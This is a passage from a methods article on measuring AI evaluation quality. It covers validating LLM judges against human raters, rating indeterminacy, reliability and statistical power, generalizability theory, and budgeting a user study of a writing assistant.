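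Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset, using 18 models. The judges passed in 71 of them (35.3 percent). The pass rate rises to 47.3 percent if each judge uses the best of five prompting techniques, but choosing the technique after seeing the results makes passing easier. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2, and they warn that a model can pass while failing to reflect the views of a smaller group.

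### Outputs with several acceptable ratings

Both tests, like most validation, use one rating per person for each output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Suppose human raters find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for some comments but pick "not toxic" when forced to choose. One language model judge also accepts both labels but picks "toxic", while a second accepts only "not toxic". The second judge agrees perfectly with the recorded labels, although only the first accepts the same labels as the human raters.

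Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected in the standard way performed 31 percent worse than judges selected with these fuller answers.

Collecting more single choices would not solve the problem. An earlier version of the paper proves that, even if raters make no mistakes, single choices show which ratings people find acceptable only when the task leaves one reasonable answer. The proof assumes that each rater has a stable set of acceptable ratings, but raters who change a quarter of their labels within two weeks may not have one. In that version's simulations, when instructions fully specified the task, one rating per output was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per output on an ambiguous task.

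### What a judge can replace

The case for LLM judges is mostly practical. They are cheap and fast, and fatigue doesn't affect their ratings. A team can rate every output of every version of its assistant instead of only a sample. If it saves an open model with its prompt and settings, it can apply the same judge again years later, which is impossible with a panel of human raters. It can't do this with a commercial model that the developer has since updated or withdrawn.

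A language model's systematic errors recur in every output it rates, so rating more outputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Language models are safest to use as raters when people can check a sample of the ratings against a clear standard, such as whether a summary contradicts its source.

A language model judge rates outputs, not users' experience, so researchers can't tell from a 5 for empathy whether the person who received the answer felt understood, trusted the assistant or found the task hard. A model can predict what users would say, but researchers need to check its predictions against real users, and do so again when the interface or the users change. A judge's ratings also can't establish whether people notice an invented reference, because that depends on what they do when they see it.

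Human ratings are becoming scarcer relative to the research that depends on them. Counts by Mei and colleagues imply that the share of papers on generating longer texts that included human evaluation fell from 61 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, while the use of LLM judges appears to have grown. Human ratings are now increasingly used to test those judges, so errors in the ratings affect more results. If three raters favour long sentences and a team uses their scores only to compare two versions of its assistant, the bias distorts one result. If the team uses the scores to choose a judge, it will tend to select one that also favours long sentences. That bias then affects every output the judge rates, including those of other teams that adopt the judge because it was validated against people. Neither replacement test would catch the problem, because a judge that shares the raters' bias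 agrees with them more than one that doesn't.

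## What measurement error does to conclusions and how to plan for it

Random error makes relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose the team behind the writing assistant wants to know whether users who trust it more also accept more of its suggestions. Error spreads out both the trust scores and the acceptance rates without making them rise and fall together, so the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

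If the trust scores have a reliability of 0.60 and the acceptance rates 0.38, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.24. The team needs about 29 users for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result (80 percent power) if the correlation is 0.50, but about 136 if it is 0.24. With 40 users, it would miss the relationship about two times in three.

Researchers sometimes reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this also magnifies the sampling error. With forty users, the 95 percent interval around 0.24 runs from −0.08 to 0.51. The correction widens it to −0.16 to 1.07, and the upper limit exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a bad morning makes users both distrustful and quick to reject suggestions, the shared error can produce an observed correlation even when the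 true one is zero.

### Comparing two interfaces

Suppose half the users see explanations beside each suggestion, and the explanations raise trust by 0.5 standard deviations of true scores. If the trust measure has a reliability of 0.5, error makes up half the variance in observed scores, so their standard deviation is √2 times that of true scores. The average gap between the groups is the same in points, but it shrinks to 0.5 / √2 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations of observed scores.

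| Reliability | Difference in observed standard deviations | Users per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 127 |

Improving the questionnaire can therefore take less effort than recruiting more users. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes four times as many items of the same quality, which would reduce the required sample by 94 users across the two groups. Adding items reduces error that comes from how users read particular items, but not error from something like a bad morning, which affects all of a user's answers.

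Lower reliability reduces power when it comes from extra measurement error, but not when it comes from people being alike. The forty colleagues who trusted the assistant about equally had a reliability of 0.33, compared with 0.60 for more varied users, but their scores were less spread out. Detecting a half-point difference would therefore take about 39 such colleagues per group, compared with 64 of the more varied users.

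### Error that more participants do not remove

Now suppose the explanations also make the assistant more pleasant, and the trust items partly measure pleasantness, which adds 0.3 points to the difference. With 2,000 users instead of 20, the confidence interval will be narrower, but the estimated difference will still be 0.3 points too high on average.

Whether an error is systematic can depend on the design. One rater's strictness can bias a whole comparison, but differences in strictness among thirty raters mostly average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated this for LLM judges using 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers. The target was the average verdict of three judges under five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95 percent interval from one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78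 percent of the time, because the large sample narrowed the interval without removing that judge's bias.

Averaging over judges cannot remove a bias they all share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated LLM scores for 120 short texts with a built-in bias toward longer texts. The scores still correlated at 0.88 with the average of simulated human raters and met the usual benchmarks for agreement. The bias even increased the apparent true-score variance, because it made the scores of long and short texts differ more. It became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with the length of each text.

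### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With twenty users per group and a reliability of 0.5, the team has about a one in five chance of a significant result. The observed difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, but the real difference is 0.35, so every significant result in the right direction is too large, on average by a factor of more than two. With 127 users per group, the average exaggeration falls to about 12 percent. Dhar and colleagues list this problem among the long-standing concerns about evaluation in NLP.

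Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. In the example, about one significant result in 200 would have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both risks for a plausible true effect, even after a study is finished. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these figures don't help researchers design studies and favors testing whether an effect exceeds the smallest one that would matter. Either approach requires the team to decide what size of difference it cares about.

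Researchers disagree about how much measurement error contributes to exaggerated effects. Gelman (2017), in an interview about an article written with Eric Loken, counts both small samples and poor instruments as "noise". Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) replies that they confused the two in their simulation, and that measurement error on its own shrinks observed effects.

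Measurement error can add to the exaggeration in statistically significant results, depending partly on the units. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.5 points and the true standard deviation is 1 point. With twenty users per group, statistically significant differences average about 0.8 points if the questionnaire is error-free and 1.1 points if its reliability is 0.5. Measured in observed standard deviations, the average is about 0.8 in both cases. A reader who sees a large standardised effect from a noisy questionnaire should not assume that the true effect is even larger.

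### How many raters to average

The Spearman-Brown formula also applies to raters. It has the same form as the formula for standardised alpha, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), but here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater's scores. If r is 0.30, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56, rising to 0.68 with five raters and 0.81 with ten. As with the ICC, these higher figures apply only if the team analyses the average of k ratings for every output.

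*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports a real case close to this example, in which six diabetes clinicians rated answers written by an AI and by clinicians. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272 for a single rater and 0.529 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Reporting both is good practice because other teams can use the single-rater figure to plan their own panels.

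Moderate agreement between raters can be enough for a comparison if they all favor the same side. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports results separately for its four raters, all of whom scored the AI higher. The AI also won 107 of 115 direct pairings. But its lead ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points depending on the rater, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

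### Splitting error by source

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error alike. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much variance comes from each source and then predicts the reliability of other designs. Suppose a pilot gives these variances for quality ratings of the writing assistant's sentences:

- 0.30 for real differences between outputs
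- 0.10 for differences in strictness between raters
- 0.60 for everything else (the residual)

Relative reliability corresponds to the consistency version of the ICC, which excludes differences in rater strictness. Relative reliability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33 for one rater and 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60 / 5) = 0.71 for five. Absolute reliability includes those differences as error and is 0.30 for one rater and 0.68 for five, the same as in the Spearman-Brown example.

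Now suppose that each rater in the pilot worked on a different day, and that 0.20 of the residual came from the day. A news story about invented quotations might make anyone who rates that morning harsher on sentences with quotations. If all five raters work in one session, they share this effect, and only the other 0.40 averages out:

relative reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 / 5) = 0.52

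| Design | Relative reliability |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.33 |
| Five raters, one session | 0.52 |
| Ten raters, one session | 0.56 |
| Unlimited raters, one session | 0.60 |
| Five raters, five different days | 0.71 |

No number of raters in one session can match five raters on separate days. The team would not notice the problem from its agreement figures, because within a single session the day's effect looks like a real difference between outputs. The coefficient would be 0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86. Spreading the raters over several days avoids this without adding ratings.

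The method needs more data than one might expect from its formulas. If each rater scores each output only once, the analysis can't separate a rater's lasting preferences from one-time errors. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has a similar limit because it has one observation for each combination of person, model and prompt format. Small panels also make estimates imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the variance in strictness between three models was estimated at 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) had seven AI raters but only two human raters, which is very few for estimating how much people differ in general.

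### What recent studies advise

For LLM judges, the main lesson is to vary the model and prompt instead of rerunning the same judge. In Kishore's simulation, repeated runs of the same judge agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94), but the relative reliability of one run was 0.74 when differences between models and prompt wordings counted as error. Five runs of the same judge raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges.

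In Messing's results from three real judges on a safety benchmark with 141 outputs, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score. Judges' disagreements about particular outputs added 16.7 percent, and differences in how prompt wording affected each judge added 12.4 percent. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original but reduced the error by only another 5 percent.

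These shares don't carry over to other tasks. On multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which need no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot on the actual task. This is sensible, although a pilot with three judges will give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ.

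*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated how to divide a fixed number of human labels between outputs and raters. It compared an AI system that reproduces people's labels perfectly with one that adds noise. For a dataset of chatbot conversations, the best design depended on the scoring method. When scoring used only the majority label, 1,000 labels were enough, with one per conversation. When it compared the full spread of opinion, 500 labels were enough, with 80 people labelling each conversation.

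The second design contains only about six conversations. That may be enough in a simulation where the weaker system has the same level of noise everywhere, but it is far too few to judge a real chatbot. The result for majority labels is easier to apply. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) supports it with a proof that the best way to spend a labeling budget when choosing the better of two yes/no classifiers is to collect one label each for more examples. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) also recommends more outputs for majority verdicts, and often more than ten raters per output to capture the range of opinion.

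Detecting smaller differences between systems takes much more data. Homan, Korn and colleagues found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that, even with 1,000 outputs, comparisons using one measure of average error needed at least 25 raters per output.

All these simulations of human labels treat each label as if it came from a new person, but real raters bring the same habits to the many outputs they label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. The number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy against the majority and from 500 to 1,000 for average error. A team should therefore count the different people who rated its outputs as well as the ratings.

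### A plan for $2,000

Suppose the team has $2,000 to find out whether a new version of the assistant writes better sentences than the old one and whether people trust it more. Users and raters earn $30 per hour, and a rater scores 60 outputs per hour.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ask five people how they understand the trust items | $75 |
| Pilot: three raters score ten sentences and a padded copy of each | $30 |
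| Brief ten raters for half an hour | $150 |
| Collect 600 ratings | $300 |
| Have each rater score 20 outputs again on another day | $100 |
| Have forty users try both versions | $1,200 |
| Total | $1,855 |

The team should do the two cheapest steps first because it may learn that it is measuring the wrong thing while there is still time to fix the problem. If the pilot raters prefer the padded sentences, the team should rewrite the instructions. It can spend the remaining $145 on replacements if users drop out.

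For the ratings, both versions respond to the same 100 prompts. Three raters could score all 200 outputs, but ten raters can supply the same number of ratings, 600, if each scores both versions' outputs for 30 prompts. Briefing the extra seven people costs $105. In the earlier example, where raters' preferences between two assistants had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, using ten raters instead of three reduces the standard error due to those preferences from 0.29 to 0.16 points. Using 300 prompts with one rater each would make the comparison slightly more precise, but the team would have no data on inter-rater agreement. The raters should work on different days. The repeated ratings will show how much of their disagreement is inconsistency.

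Each user spends half an hour with each version, in counterbalanced order, and fills in the trust questionnaire after each. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 across users and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, forty users give 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.4 points. With two separate groups of twenty, the difference would have to be about 0.9 points for the same power. A bad experience with the first version may affect trust in the second, so the team should also compare the users' first scores, even though that comparison will be imprecise. Sessions should take place over several days so that one outage can't affect everyone.

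The team should calculate Cronbach's alpha and omega for the trust items, since neither requires new data. Forty users are too few for factor analysis, so the team should skip it and use an established questionnaire without changing the items. The team lacks the resources to repeat the whole study, but it can publish the outputs, instructions and individual ratings so that another lab can repeat it.

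The team should also skip the test-retest check, which would cost about $400 if each user received $10 for a short second session. The team mainly wants to know the average difference between two versions, and the confidence interval for that difference already includes the random error in users' scores. Without a retest, the paper should describe trust as users' attitude on the day of the study, not as a lasting one. If the team instead wants to identify which users trust the assistant too much, it needs the retest more than the quality ratings. Dropping the ratings and their pilot would free $580, enough to cover the retest.
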